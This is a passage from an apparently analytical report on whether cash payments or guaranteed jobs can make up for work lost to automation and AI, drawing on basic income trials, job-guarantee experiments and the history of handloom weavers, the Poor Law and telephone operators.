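The trial can't show how people without jobs would respond, because it excluded anyone on long-term unemployment benefit. The state would have cut their benefits by up to the full amount of the payment. About 94% of participants were working for pay at the start, and only 4% were looking for work.

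The German trial therefore does not show that €1,200 a month more than makes up for unemployment, even though its gain in life satisfaction of 0.351 SD was larger than the fall of 0.28 SD that Gedikli and colleagues found when people lost their jobs. The average recipient had a net income of about €1,945 a month, which the payment raised to about €3,145. If that person had lost their job to automation, €1,200 would have left them €745 a month worse off than before. Bohmann and colleagues suspect that recipients gained as much as they did partly because they kept working, and cite Jahoda's list of what a job provides besides pay.

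### The American trial

The closest American counterpart had nearly ten times as many recipients. The research organisation OpenResearch studied 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois. From November 2020 to October 2023, 1,000 of them received $1,000 a month and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. The start-up investor Y Combinator financed the trial. Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI, was Y Combinator's president when the trial was conceived, and he wrote in 2016 that he expected some form of national basic income eventually.

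Participants were much poorer than the Germans. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, and 42% had no job, according to Pathways to Work, a US government database that gives the trial its highest rating for design. Not all of those without jobs were looking for work, since many participants had young children or a disability.

*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that recipients had much less stress and psychological distress than the controls in the first year, and fewer problems affording food. By the second year, their mental health was no better than that of the controls. The results averaged over the whole trial rule out a gain in mental health of more than 0.028 SD. Neither surveys nor blood tests showed any improvement in physical health.

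Life satisfaction and daily mood followed the same pattern. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, revised January 2026) reports that both improved in the first year, but the gains shrank in the second and had disappeared by the third, so a one-year trial would have found only the improvement.

The payment also lowered recipients' labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and their work by one to two hours a week. In the July 2024 version of the paper, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *The employment effects of a guaranteed income* (2024), the fall in participation was only 2.0 points. Recipients' partners cut their hours too. For every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents.

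Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The payments did not clearly lead to the better jobs, training or new businesses that supporters of UBI often hope a secure income will make possible. Vivalt and colleagues asked about 35 aspects of job quality and found no improvement. They can rule out an average raise of more than 58 cents an hour. Spells without work lasted 8.6 months instead of 7.8, and recipients who looked for a job sent fewer applications. More recipients wanted to start a business, but there was no clear increase in the number who did. Recipients in their twenties appeared to study more, although this could be due to chance.

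Recipients chose to work less, so these findings don't prove that doing so was bad for them. But the American results give little reason to expect that the payments would help a displaced worker find equally good work.

### Why the German and American results differ

The two trials paid similar sums for the same length of time to people of the same ages, so the contrast needs explaining.

| | Germany | United States |
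|---|---|---|
| People per household | 1 | 3.0 on average |
| Increase in household income | 46% to 110% | About 40% |
| In work at the start | 94% | 58% |
| Recruitment | Public call for a basic income trial | Mostly letters offering "$50 or more" a month |
| Payment saved | More than a third | Little or none |
| Effect on participation in work | None found | −4.1 percentage points |
| Average effect on mental health | Between 0.16 and 0.45 SD | 0.028 SD at most |

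Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between the German and American results. The German sample was small, but the lowest plausible gain there is still more than five times the highest plausible gain in the United States.

Bohmann and colleagues think that the American payment was spread too thinly. Divided among three people, $1,000 comes to about $333 each, while each German had the equivalent of roughly $1,300. If the gain in mental health were proportional to the money per person, the Americans should have gained about a quarter as much as the Germans, or 0.08 SD, which Miller and colleagues' results rule out. Dividing by three also exaggerates how thinly the money was spread, because people who live together share the rent and the heating.

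The American payment relieved a lot of stress in the first year, which is hard to reconcile with the possibility that a payment has to pass some threshold before it changes a person's life.

The Germans could also decide alone how to spend the money, while Americans who lived with relatives may have had to negotiate or give some of it up. In *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics*, Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues (2026) found that the other members of recipients' households earned about $1,700 a year less. This fits the idea that families absorbed part of the benefit, since some of the money in effect paid for relatives to work less. But the payment hardly changed who made decisions at home, and there were some signs that couples got on better.

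Another difference is that nearly everyone in Germany has health insurance, whereas 29% of the American participants had none at the start and 27% had gone without care because of the cost. But medical bills probably don't explain why the American recipients felt no better, because they spent only about $20 a month more on medical care than the controls did, or about 2% of the payment.

The pandemic might explain the American gains in the first year, when many people faced sudden hardship and a steady payment was especially useful. The German payments also began during the pandemic, but recipients still felt better in 2025, which the pandemic doesn't explain.

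Bohmann and colleagues also suggest that Americans who stopped working lost the social benefits of a job, which offset what they gained from the money. But too few people stopped working for this to offset gains across the whole group. If 4.1% of recipients left work and their mental health worsened by 0.5 SD, as it does for the average unemployed person, the average across all recipients would fall by only 0.02 SD.

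Saving looks like a more promising explanation. The average German participant started with about €25,000 in wealth and a steady job, and could save much of the payment. Vivalt and colleagues found that the Americans spent nearly everything they received or used it to work less. Their assets grew by at most $2,000, and their debts grew by about as much. After two years of payments, a car repair or a month without work could still have been an emergency for many of them. The payments may therefore have given the Germans lasting security and the Americans a higher standard of living that they soon got used to.

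That is a guess, since neither trial varied how much people could save. If it is right, it weakens the case for replacing wages with a UBI. People who need the whole payment for rent and food would be in much the same position as the Americans, even if they had once been as comfortable as the Germans. Displaced workers would fare better if they had savings, a working partner or generous unemployment insurance on top of the UBI.

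How people joined the trials may also matter. Germans who applied to a basic income campaign may have had plans for the money, while most of the Americans were answering a letter. Researchers could test this by repeating the German trial with people picked at random, as Finland did.

### Other trials, and payments linked to AI

The US government had already tested a negative income tax in several places in the 1970s. The sociologists Peggy Thoits and Michael Hannan studied the experiments in Seattle and Denver and reported in 1979 that the payments did not generally reduce psychological distress, and that distress rose in some groups. Early analyses also suggested that the payments broke up marriages, but Vivalt and colleagues found no such effect in the recent trial.

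Several smaller American trials have run since 2018. One in Compton, California, paid an average of $450 a month for two years, and another, in four cities, paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. Bohmann and colleagues know of no recent trial in a rich country besides their own that found lasting gains in mental health. This leaves the German result without support from other recent trials in rich countries, but doesn't refute it, because the other payments were generally smaller or shorter.

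The effects on work are disputed. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a working paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, counts 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. In the 30 that were randomised and published results on employment, the payments raised the share of people in work by an average of 0.8 percentage points. This is close to no effect, but the OpenResearch trial, one of the largest, found a clear fall in labour-force participation.

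The Economic Security Project, which campaigns for cash payments, is more positive. Its *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) draws on more than 40 pilots and concludes that cash strengthens employment. But it combines randomised trials with weaker studies and participants' own accounts. People who join a programme when they are short of money often find work within a year anyway, so a rise in employment without a control group is weak evidence that the cash helped. The group's *Right on Time* (2026) argues that cash has its largest effect during transitions in people's lives. That would be encouraging for displaced workers if it holds for the loss of an occupation.

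No randomised trial of regular cash payments to workers displaced by AI seems to have published results by December 2026. Pilots in the San Francisco Bay Area, which Google helped to fund, had a similar motive but helped a different group. They paid about $1,300 a month for a year. The *New York Times* reporter Eli Tan followed some of the recipients, who were already living on public assistance, but did not compare them with a control group. In an interview for Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026), Tan recalls that the money let them take their children to an amusement park or order whatever they wanted in a restaurant.

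One of them, Ms. Weeks, was living in Santa Cruz with her 14-month-old son when her grandfather died. Within three months of her first payment, her mother and sister had moved in and were sleeping on an air mattress and the couch. The $1,300 was helping to support four people, or about $325 each, while she studied at a community college. Her case shows how quickly a payment meant for one person can be shared among a family, and why the recipient might want that, since the money allowed her to take her relatives in.

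The "AI Dividend" reaches workers whom AI has harmed, but only 25 to 50 of them. Even with 50 recipients and a very large control group, the margin of error would be about ±0.28 standard deviations, so researchers could miss an effect nearly as large as the German one.

### What no trial has tested

A full test of the claim about displaced workers would require paying a permanent income to everyone in a place where many people's occupations had disappeared. No trial has come close to this, and the permanence of the payments, their universality and the loss of occupations could each change the results.

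A German recipient aged 30 could count on €43,200 in total, whereas payments until the age of 67 would have come to about €530,000. Having 37 years of payments might make it sensible to give up a career, which would be rash with only three. Trials therefore probably underestimate how many people would stop working under a UBI. They may also underestimate the relief it would bring, if Fryer was right that uncertainty about the future causes much of the harm.

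A trial pays only a few people, so it raises their incomes relative to everyone else's. The average German participant's net income was €1,934 a month, below the national average of €2,353, and the payment raised it to €3,134. Had everyone received €1,200, the national average would have been €3,553 before any new taxes, and the participant would still have been below it. Some of the German gain in life satisfaction may come from overtaking other people, which a universal payment cannot offer to everyone. A universal payment would also need taxes to fund it and might affect wages and rents, and trials that pay 107 or even 1,000 people can't measure any of these effects.

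Some programmes pay everyone in a place. Alaska pays its residents an annual dividend, but it was only $1,606 in 2019. In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly is paying all the adults in some villages for twelve years, but these adults are mostly poor farmers and traders and have not lost careers to automation.

The main limitation of these trials is who took part. Almost all the German participants had jobs, and the Finnish participants were unemployed in a country where other people were still getting hired. Nobody has given a regular income to translators or bookkeepers who can no longer sell their skills and then followed them for a decade. Nor has anyone in a rich country offered some of these workers the payment and others a job at the same pay, although an experiment in a refugee camp did compare cash with work.

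Cost is not the only obstacle to a long trial of regular payments to displaced workers. The 122 American pilot programmes gave recipients $481 million between 2017 and 2025, enough to pay 2,000 displaced workers $1,000 a month for 20 years.

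## Trials that offer work instead of money

The cash trials raised people's incomes without changing their work much. A more direct test of whether income can make up for lost work is to give two groups of jobless people the same money but have only one group work for it. Both groups should gain about equally if Fryer's theory is right, but the group with jobs should gain more if Jahoda's theory or identity theory is right.

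Economists have tested offering work instead of money with refugees in Bangladesh. Participants in an Austrian job guarantee were more like displaced workers in a rich country, but their jobs paid more than the benefits they replaced, so the results don't separate the effect of working from the effect of the extra money.

### The same pay with and without a job

Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022), in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, recruited 745 Rohingya refugees aged 18 to 45, who were living in camps after fleeing ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. The researchers assigned whole blocks of the camps at random to one of three groups:

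- In 33 blocks, participants received 50 taka ($0.60) a week for answering a short survey.
- In another 33, they received 450 taka ($5.30) a week for answering the same survey.
- In the remaining 83, they received a job that paid 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, which also came to 450 taka.

450 taka was enough to at least double the weekly consumption of people who lived mainly on rations. The job lasted eight weeks and took about two and a half hours per working day. Four times a day, workers walked around their block and recorded what 15 of their neighbours were doing, using picture sheets that required no reading. The researchers told the workers that aid organisations needed the data to plan services. Everyone in the third group accepted the job.

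The job raised wellbeing by 0.21 units on an index of seven measures, including depression, stress, self-worth and life satisfaction. The cash alone raised it by 0.06, which could be chance. The difference between the two is very unlikely to be chance, and less than a third of the job's benefit seems to have come from the pay. Workers' depression scores improved by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 in a year-long counselling programme for Rohingya mothers that ran in the camps at about the same time. Workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where it is hard to fake a better result to please a researcher.

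Life satisfaction, however, rose clearly in both groups. This is nearly the reverse of the pattern in studies of unemployment benefits, where money seemed to protect people's health more than their satisfaction. The refugees may have been so poor that doubling their consumption changed how they saw their lives. Still, the best experimental evidence for work over money doesn't extend to life satisfaction, the measure that usually falls most when people in rich countries lose their jobs.

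At the end of the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked what was the lowest wage they would accept. About 70% were willing to work for nothing. The researchers then offered these people 200 taka, roughly the average participant's savings, to answer a survey instead. More than three-quarters of them, or about 55% of all the workers, still chose the unpaid work. The abstract of the published version, by Hussam and colleagues, gives 66% as the share who would forgo cash to work unpaid, so the exact figure is unclear, but both figures are majorities.

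Some of these people may have hoped that the work would lead to another job. To check, the researchers gave half the participants a certificate to show employers, but it made no difference to their wellbeing. Six weeks after the trial, the former workers were no more likely than the cash recipients to have found a job or to expect one.

### Why the work helped

The researchers think the best explanation is self-worth within the family. They asked participants to rate their own value to their family on a scale where the most respected member scored 10. Work improved this rating by 0.17 standard deviations compared with cash. Social contact seems to have mattered little. Workers had only about half a conversation more per day than cash recipients, a difference that could be due to chance, and the extra conversations came on days when they weren't working. Giving some workers a calendar of their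 working days in advance did not improve their wellbeing, which is weak evidence against the idea that they had lacked a timetable.

Almost all the difference in self-worth between participants given work and those given only cash was among men. Men rated themselves higher with the job but lower with only the cash, while women rated themselves higher with either. Hussam and colleagues suggest that men who are expected to provide for their families may find a handout humiliating. This explanation is closer to identity theory than to Jahoda's list. The result also casts some doubt on the hope that unemployment stops hurting once it is common, since only 11% of participants had worked in the previous month and the men still seemed to feel the lack of a job.

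Work schedules varied from week to week, so the researchers could compare people who had just finished a shift with people who had last worked several days before. Each day since the last shift lowered wellbeing by about 0.1 standard deviations, so people seemed to benefit from doing the work, and not only from being able to say they had a job. Taken literally, this estimate also suggests that much of the benefit fades within days, but former workers were still doing better on some measures six weeks after the job ended.

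These explanations are less secure than the main result, because the researchers randomised the job but not the feelings it produced.

Life in the camps also differs greatly from that of a laid-off office worker in Ohio. Refugees have no legal right to work in Bangladesh, and military checkpoints make it risky to look for informal jobs outside the camps. On a typical day, men sat completely idle for two and a half hours. At the start of the trial, 78% of participants screened positive for depression, and many had lost friends or relatives in the violence. A little purposeful activity might do far more for people in that position than for someone with a car, hobbies and a choice of clubs. The job was also pleasant, with short hours and a mild employer, and it ended before anyone had much time to get bored. The researchers call the trial a proof of concept and warn against applying its results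 elsewhere.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

The Austrian trial took place in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployed families ninety years earlier. From October 2020 to March 2024, the public employment service promised a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first took about eight weeks of training. Of the 112 people who were eligible during the programme, 80 found a job. Thirteen found ordinary jobs and 22 found subsidised jobs with private employers. The other 45 joined a new social enterprise, where people renovated furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents and planned a bike trail.

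The service adapted the jobs to people's health and family duties, and participants could propose projects of their own. Full-time pay was about €1,500 a month, the minimum under Austria's collective agreements, while the average wage in the municipality was €3,308. People could refuse the job and keep their full unemployment benefits, according to a briefing from INET Oxford (2023), an economics research institute. Everyone who received an offer after the training still took it.

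Kasy and Lehner, who helped design the trial, sorted the first 62 participants into 31 pairs of similar people. They chose one person from each pair at random to start first. In February 2021, when one group had started work and the other was still waiting, they surveyed both. They also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no job guarantee, and repeated the surveys a year later.

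Every outcome except income is scored from 0 to 1, and higher scores are better. The last column compares all participants with the unemployed people in the other towns. An asterisk marks a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Working, 2021 | Waiting, 2021 | Difference, 2021 | Difference from other towns, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,280 | €888 | +€392* | +€136 |
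| Economic security | 0.592 | 0.443 | +0.149* | +0.119* |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.641 | 0.442 | +0.199* | – |
| Social recognition | 0.753 | 0.615 | +0.138* | – |
| Regular activity | 0.667 | 0.555 | +0.111 | – |
| Social interaction | 0.654 | 0.569 | +0.085 | – |
| Shared purpose | 0.616 | 0.553 | +0.063 | – |
| Time structure | 0.721 | 0.670 | +0.050 | – |
| Average of the six rows above | 0.675 | 0.568 | +0.108* | +0.130* |
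| Social status | 0.590 | 0.604 | −0.013 | +0.132* |
| Wellbeing | 0.732 | 0.584 | +0.148* | – |
| Freedom from depression | 0.689 | 0.644 | +0.045 | +0.037 |

All five of Jahoda's latent benefits improved, but social recognition is the only one whose gain is unlikely to be chance. Even that depends on a lenient test that ignores the possibility that the jobs did harm. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner write that the programme also produced large improvements in time structure and shared purpose. The table doesn't support such a strong claim, but with only 43 people answering these questions, it doesn't refute it either. The first group had also been in work for only about half of the days since the programme began, so actually having a job may have about twice the effect shown in the table.

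The trial doesn't isolate the effect of work from that of money, because the first group's income was 44% higher. Less financial strain accounts for nearly a third of the gain in the six-part average. There is one hint that money was not the main cause. In 2021, the first group's income was about €394 a month higher than that of unemployed people in the other towns. By 2022, the income gap between all participants and those towns had shrunk to €136, but the gap in the six-part average had grown slightly, from 0.115 to 0.130. But participants still felt much more secure financially in 2022, and that may have mattered more than the amount they earned.

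People who had started work rated their social status no higher than people who were still waiting, but both groups rated it higher than unemployed people in the other towns did. Kasy and Lehner think the promise of a job had already improved how people saw themselves. That would fit identity theory, since someone who knows in February that they will start work in April no longer sees themselves as simply unemployed. But the respondents in the other towns may also have been unusual, because only about a third of those the researchers approached there answered, compared with about three-quarters of the participants in Gramatneusiedl.

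The Austrian trial found no clear improvement in depression or anxiety, unlike the trial in the refugee camps. The Austrian participants were probably much less depressed to begin with, and the sample was too small to rule out a useful improvement.

### Effects on other workers and the cost

Kasy and Lehner found no sign that a guaranteed job made people stop looking for ordinary work or pushed others out of jobs. People who had been unemployed for less than nine months, and so could not yet join, found jobs faster than similar people elsewhere. Long-term unemployment fell by about 1.5% of the working-age population, with no offsetting rise in short-term unemployment.

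This is only weak evidence about what a national programme would do. The fall in total unemployment was no larger than the ordinary ups and downs in the 25 comparison towns, and a few dozen gardeners and carpenters were unlikely to disrupt a regional labour market.

Estimates of the programme's cost have changed over time. In 2023, INET Oxford forecast a cost of €29,841 per person per year, about the same as a year of unemployment benefits, and described this as "zero net costs". In a February 2025 version of their paper, Kasy and Lehner estimated that the programme cost the employment service an additional €388 a month and raised participants' income by the same amount. In the latest version, which a journal accepted in February 2026, they estimate that it cost €237 per participant per month and raised participants' income by only €102.

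On these figures, the programme was worth the money if its benefits besides income were worth at least €135 a month to each participant. That seems a low price for company, recognition and something to do, but others may value them differently.

### What happens after the guaranteed job ends

Most evaluations of public employment programmes measure whether participants later find ordinary jobs, and Kasy and Lehner note that participants usually have not. In Gramatneusiedl, participants spent 198 days in unsubsidised jobs over three and a half years, compared with 169 for similar people in the other towns. This gain is modest beside the 556 days they spent in subsidised jobs.

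A larger Austrian programme, which offered long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over up to two years of fully subsidised work, had much better results. Ahammer, Halla and colleagues (2026), in *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers*, used the age limit as a natural experiment, since people just under 50 are otherwise much like those just over it. Two years after the programme ended, participation had raised the share in unsubsidised employment by 43 percentage points. Most of the gain came from people who moved to new firms and industries. Like Kasy and Lehner, Ahammer and colleagues found no sign that the programme took jobs from other people. The programme had no measurable effect on participants' health in the short run.

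These results are encouraging for older displaced workers if employers still want to hire people. A subsidised job may help by showing an employer that a 55-year-old can still do the work, but that matters less if a machine can do it more cheaply.

The Civilian Conservation Corps, an American programme, employed poor young men between 1933 and 1942, mostly to plant trees and build parks. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) traced former members through census, military and death records. Men who had served longer were taller, lived longer and earned more over their lifetimes. Longer service did not improve their employment or wages in the short run, so an evaluation that stopped after a few years would have missed most of the benefit.

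Job Corps, which offers training and usually housing to disadvantaged young people, had more mixed results. *Does Job Corps Work?* (Schochet, Burghardt and McConnell, 2008) reports a randomised trial in which the programme raised earnings for several years, but the gains lasted only for the oldest participants.

Neither programme isolates the value of work. The Conservation Corps also gave its members food, shelter and medical care, and their gain in height suggests that the food mattered. Job Corps is mainly a training scheme. Both served people at the start of their working lives, so their results may be more relevant to graduates who can't get a first job than to people who lose a career at 50.

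### Whether created jobs can restore status

People may not gain much respect from a job that the government created only to employ them. The job in the refugee camps is a partial counterexample, since researchers invented it for the experiment and the workers still felt more valuable to their families. But the workers believed that the data would be useful, and their standing in the wider community hardly improved once the researchers accounted for the change within the family.

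Pay and past experience matter too. The Gramatneusiedl jobs paid less than half the average local wage. The first participants had been unemployed for about four and a half of the previous ten years, and more than half had only compulsory schooling, so for many the job was a step up. A laid-off paralegal might see the same job as a public loss of status. In their brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, Kasy and Lehner argue that long-term unemployed people may benefit more from a guaranteed job, and people with fewer disadvantages more from the autonomy and safety of a UBI. If they are right, many of the first people AI displaces may be poor candidates for a job guarantee, at least until they have been out of work for a while.

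Kasy and Lehner think that a job guarantee, like a UBI, would carry no stigma because it is open to everyone. But the people who took a guaranteed job would mostly be those without a better offer, so having one could still carry a stigma.

Supporters of a job guarantee can reply that status depends heavily on whether the work is useful, and that towns have plenty of useful work that nobody pays for. Jobs also don't have to be prestigious to feel worthwhile. Hussam and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of workers in occupations that sociologists consider useless or alienating said their work was meaningful. That makes it more plausible that people could find a guaranteed job in a public garden meaningful, although finding one's own work meaningful is different from having other people respect it.

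### Whether there would be enough work

The social enterprise in Gramatneusiedl employed 45 people in an area with about 4,000 workers. If automation put a fifth of them out of work, the area would need about 800 guaranteed jobs, and useful tasks such as gardening would soon run out. Machines might also do many of the tasks better. Someone who spends a week restoring a chair that a robot could restore in an hour may well feel that the job isn't real work.

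One reply is that people will still want humans to do some work, such as keeping elderly people company, even if machines can do it. A government could also pay for work that would never make a profit.

Shorter hours would spread the available work among more people. Refugees benefited from a job that took about seven and a half hours a week. If so few hours also benefited people elsewhere, five people could share one full-time job. But each would earn only a fifth of the wage, so they would also need a UBI or some other income. None of these trials took place where machines had taken over most of the work, so they can't show whether a job guarantee on that scale would still feel like employment.

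Kasy and Lehner point out that a guaranteed job, like a UBI, would strengthen the bargaining position even of people who never take it. But this benefit would shrink as the number of private jobs fell.

### Whether the offer would become a duty

Once a job is available to everyone, a finance minister may ask why the state should support people who turn it down. Austrian law already lets the employment service cut the benefits of people who refuse a suitable job. The service waived this rule for the guaranteed jobs in Gramatneusiedl but kept it for the training that came first. A later government could easily apply it to the jobs as well.

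The brief argues against compulsion because anyone who would be better off in the job can choose it. A requirement therefore affects only people who would rather do something else. This assumes that people know what is good for them, which isn't always true of someone who is depressed. Still, the unpaid work in the camps and the full take-up in Austria suggest that most people will take a decent job without threats.

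Jahoda thought people benefited partly from having to turn up. A job can impose that kind of obligation even if the benefits office doesn't require anyone to take it. The refugees, for example, had to hand in their sheets at the end of each working day, and they could lose a week's pay if they did the work badly three weeks in a row. A UBI alongside a job guarantee would let people refuse a bad job without going hungry, which is a good reason to treat the two policies as complements, as Kasy and Lehner do.

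## Workers displaced by machines in the past

No trial has followed people after their whole occupation disappeared, but machines have shrunk or wiped out many occupations. British handloom weavers, American telephone operators and American factory workers are well-documented examples. In each case it matters who lost out, what income support they had, what happened to their health and social standing, and whether the people who gained from the machines compensated them.

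### Handloom weavers

Machines at first made weavers prosperous. From the 1770s, spinning mills produced cheap yarn, which increased the demand for weavers, and people could learn the trade quickly and work at home. In the best years, between about 1780 and 1800, weavers reputedly worked four days a week and earned 40 shillings, according to *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024). By the 1830s they worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, for a fraction of those earnings.

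The table shows the British cotton industry, with weekly earnings in old pence (12 to the shilling).

| | 1806 | 1820 | About 1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handloom weavers | 184,000 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| Their weekly earnings | 240 | 99 | 75 |
| Weekly earnings in cotton factories | 121 | 124 | – |
| Power looms | Few | 14,150 | At least 100,000 (in 1833) |

Most of the fall in handloom weavers' earnings came before there were many power looms, although Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom for it. Even if each power loom did the work of three handlooms in 1820, together they replaced only about 42,000 weavers, and the number of handloom weavers was still growing. Too many people had taken up a trade that was easy to enter, and the wars with France had closed foreign markets. After 1820 the machines mattered much more. By the mid-1820s a power loom was up to seven and a half times as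 fast as a handloom, so the power looms of 1833 could have done the work of as many as 750,000 weavers.

Unlike most displaced workers, the hand-loom weavers kept their trade and worked far too much, but they lost their standing as they became poor. Emerson Tennent, the MP for Belfast, told the House of Commons that he remembered when weavers there had whitewashed houses and little flower gardens. By 1835, he said, their families wore rags and "were ashamed to appear in public" (Hansard, *Hand-loom Weavers*). The Scottish MP John Maxwell said that weavers who had no decent clothes for church stopped going, and in time almost stopped wanting to. Similarly, the people of Marienthal stopped borrowing library books, even though they were free.

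The weavers' experience fits Fryer's theory better than Jahoda's, because they lost their money but kept most of what Jahoda thought a job supplies. It also suggests that a guaranteed job would do little for people's standing if it paid very badly. Tennent and Maxwell were pleading for a relief bill and had reason to exaggerate, although Acemoglu and Johnson point out that witnesses unsympathetic to the workers described similar poverty. England had no national register of deaths until 1837, so nobody can reliably say how many weavers the collapse killed.

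By 1820 handloom weavers earned about a fifth less than factory workers, but most still didn't move to the factories. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that a weaver who entered a mill fell in status from a self-motivated man, however poor, to a "hand". If so, many weavers gave up income to keep their independence.

But few of the weavers had much choice. Factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Factory wages were also worth less than they seem. Brown found in *The Condition of England and the Standard of Living* that power-loom weavers needed substantially higher pay to make up for the high rents and poor sanitation of the cities.

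### What the weavers asked Parliament for

Before 1832, fewer than one British man in ten could vote, and landowners dominated Parliament. The weavers asked Parliament several times for a legal minimum wage. In 1808 George Rose proposed one and told MPs that the employers agreed. Robert Peel, a rich cotton manufacturer and the father of the later prime minister, replied that hardly any employers supported it, and Rose withdrew the proposal the same day, according to Hansard. When weavers petitioned again in 1809, another MP called a minimum wage a "most ruinous principle", according to Hansard.

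Opponents of a minimum wage made a serious argument that employers forced by law to pay more would dismiss the slower weavers, and that higher wages would tempt parents to bring up still more children in an overcrowded trade. A minimum wage would probably have helped some weavers and harmed others.

Parliament also refused to give the weavers money, which that argument doesn't justify. In 1811 a committee considered paying them out of public revenue. It lamented their distress but concluded that such grants would be "utterly inefficacious as to every good purpose", according to Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers*. It also worried that other groups would expect the same, but that is a political objection, unrelated to whether the money would have helped.

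A parliamentary committee investigated the weavers' distress in 1834 and 1835, after Parliament had given more middle-class men the vote. The committee recommended regulating wages by law, and Maxwell asked for permission to introduce a bill. Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, called the idea a delusion, and MPs voted it down by 129 to 41. Several advised the weavers to find other work. Maxwell answered that the weavers had nowhere to go, since farming already had too many workers and the other trades kept newcomers out to protect their own wages.

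One supporter of the bill, William Gillon, asked why weavers deserved less than slave owners. When Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Gillon offered to second a grant of the same size for the weavers. Another MP said that 800,000 people lived by weaving. Gillon's grant would have given them £25 each, or nearly two years' earnings for a weaver paid five and a half shillings a week. The government had found the money for people with property, so cost can't have been the only reason it refused the weavers.

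A royal commission then studied the weavers until 1841, with no more success. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, defends the lack of state support on the grounds that the trade was doomed. It argues that the only useful help was to get people out of the trade, and that this was a job for individuals and charities. Wealthy Scots did pay into large relief funds for weavers during the slumps of 1819 and 1826. According to the book, they gave more than the English upper classes would have, because English weavers could turn to the Poor Law.

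### The parish allowances and the reform of 1834

Under the Poor Law, every English parish had to support people who couldn't earn enough to live on, and taxed the occupiers of local land and houses to pay for this. About 9% of the population received this support each year from 1813 to 1815. Some parishes also topped up low wages according to the size of a worker's family and the price of bread. Magistrates meeting at Speenhamland in Berkshire drew up the best-known scale for these top-ups in 1795.

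In 1834 a royal commission reported that these allowances made labourers idle, lowered their wages and encouraged them to have too many children. Parliament passed a new Poor Law the same year. In principle, anyone fit to work now had to enter a workhouse to get help, and the authorities deliberately made workhouses monotonous and confining.

The commission's account still influences arguments about basic income. When Richard Nixon's government was considering a minimum income for poor families, an adviser circulated extracts about Speenhamland as a warning (Block and Somers, 2003, *In the Shadow of Speenhamland*). In 2000, a Canadian newspaper used the same example to argue against a guaranteed income. Left-wing writers have their own version, in which employers cut wages because the parish would make up the difference.

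Block and Somers think that both versions are largely wrong. Few parishes used a bread scale for long. They adopted it when harvests failed, and spending dropped again almost as soon as wheat became cheaper. After the wars ended in 1815, parishes used it mainly to support farm workers without work in winter. Farming does not seem to have suffered either. Wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, while the number of men working on farms rose only about 8%. The commission had relied heavily on stories from clergymen and other local officials, and hardly anyone had asked the recipients.

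Clark and Page (2019), in *Welfare reform, 1834*, compared parishes where the reform cut relief sharply with parishes where it changed little, and found no evidence of the harm the commission had described. Their main test uses farmland rents, because landowners ultimately paid much of the cost of relief. If relief had also made workers idle, cutting it by £1 should have raised rents by more than £1, because landowners would have gained from better work as well as lower taxes. In their 2008 draft, rents rose by only about £0.25 for each £1 cut. The estimate is imprecise, and without controls for local conditions the same method gives £1.04, but neither figure suggests large hidden costs. If allowances had been keeping surplus workers in the countryside, people should also have left the parishes with the deepest cuts, but they didn't.

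Clark and Page's best guess is that landowners gained so little because farmers had to raise wages when the allowances stopped, which would mean that part of the relief had been subsidising employers. Block and Somers doubt that farmers deliberately cut pay to exploit the allowances, because the best workers would have gone to another farm. Even if some did, the lesson for UBI is limited. A parish that guaranteed a family 12 shillings a week would pay an extra shilling if the employer paid one less, whereas a UBI stays the same whatever the employer pays.

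The allowances are better evidence about poor farm labourers than about weavers, most of whom lived further north. In 1829–33 the most rural parishes of the south-east spent £1.18 per inhabitant on relief, compared with £0.25 in the most urban parishes of the north. The reform then cut average spending by about a third in the south-east but by less than a tenth in the north.

Still, industrial workers in the north protested fiercely against the new law. They had little money to lose, so they probably objected to the threat of the workhouse. A weaver of forty years told the parliamentary inquiry that he expected to end up under the new system and felt he did not deserve it. To someone like him, a small payment without conditions might have been worth much more than the same sum in a workhouse.

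### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, connecting telephone calls by hand was one of the most common jobs for American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed automatic switching in more than half of the national telephone network, and callers began to dial numbers themselves. Cities automated in different years, so *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) could compare women in cities that had automated with women in cities that had not.

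*Automation and the Plight of Young Workers*, an earlier draft of the study, reports that once a city had dial service, the number of young women in later cohorts who worked as operators quickly fell by 50% to 80% and never recovered. Those jobs had made up about 2% of young women's employment. But young women in these cities were no less likely to have a job than before. More of them did secretarial or other office work, and others took less skilled service jobs.

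The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross traced them from one census to the next and found that ten years later they were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations or not working. The local employment rate did not reflect this, because other women had taken the new jobs.

Telephone operators who lost their jobs in the 1920s had no public unemployment insurance. Congress created the national system only in 1935, and most states didn't pay benefits until 1938 or later. Many of the women presumably relied on parents or husbands. No public program compensated them out of the savings from automatic switching.

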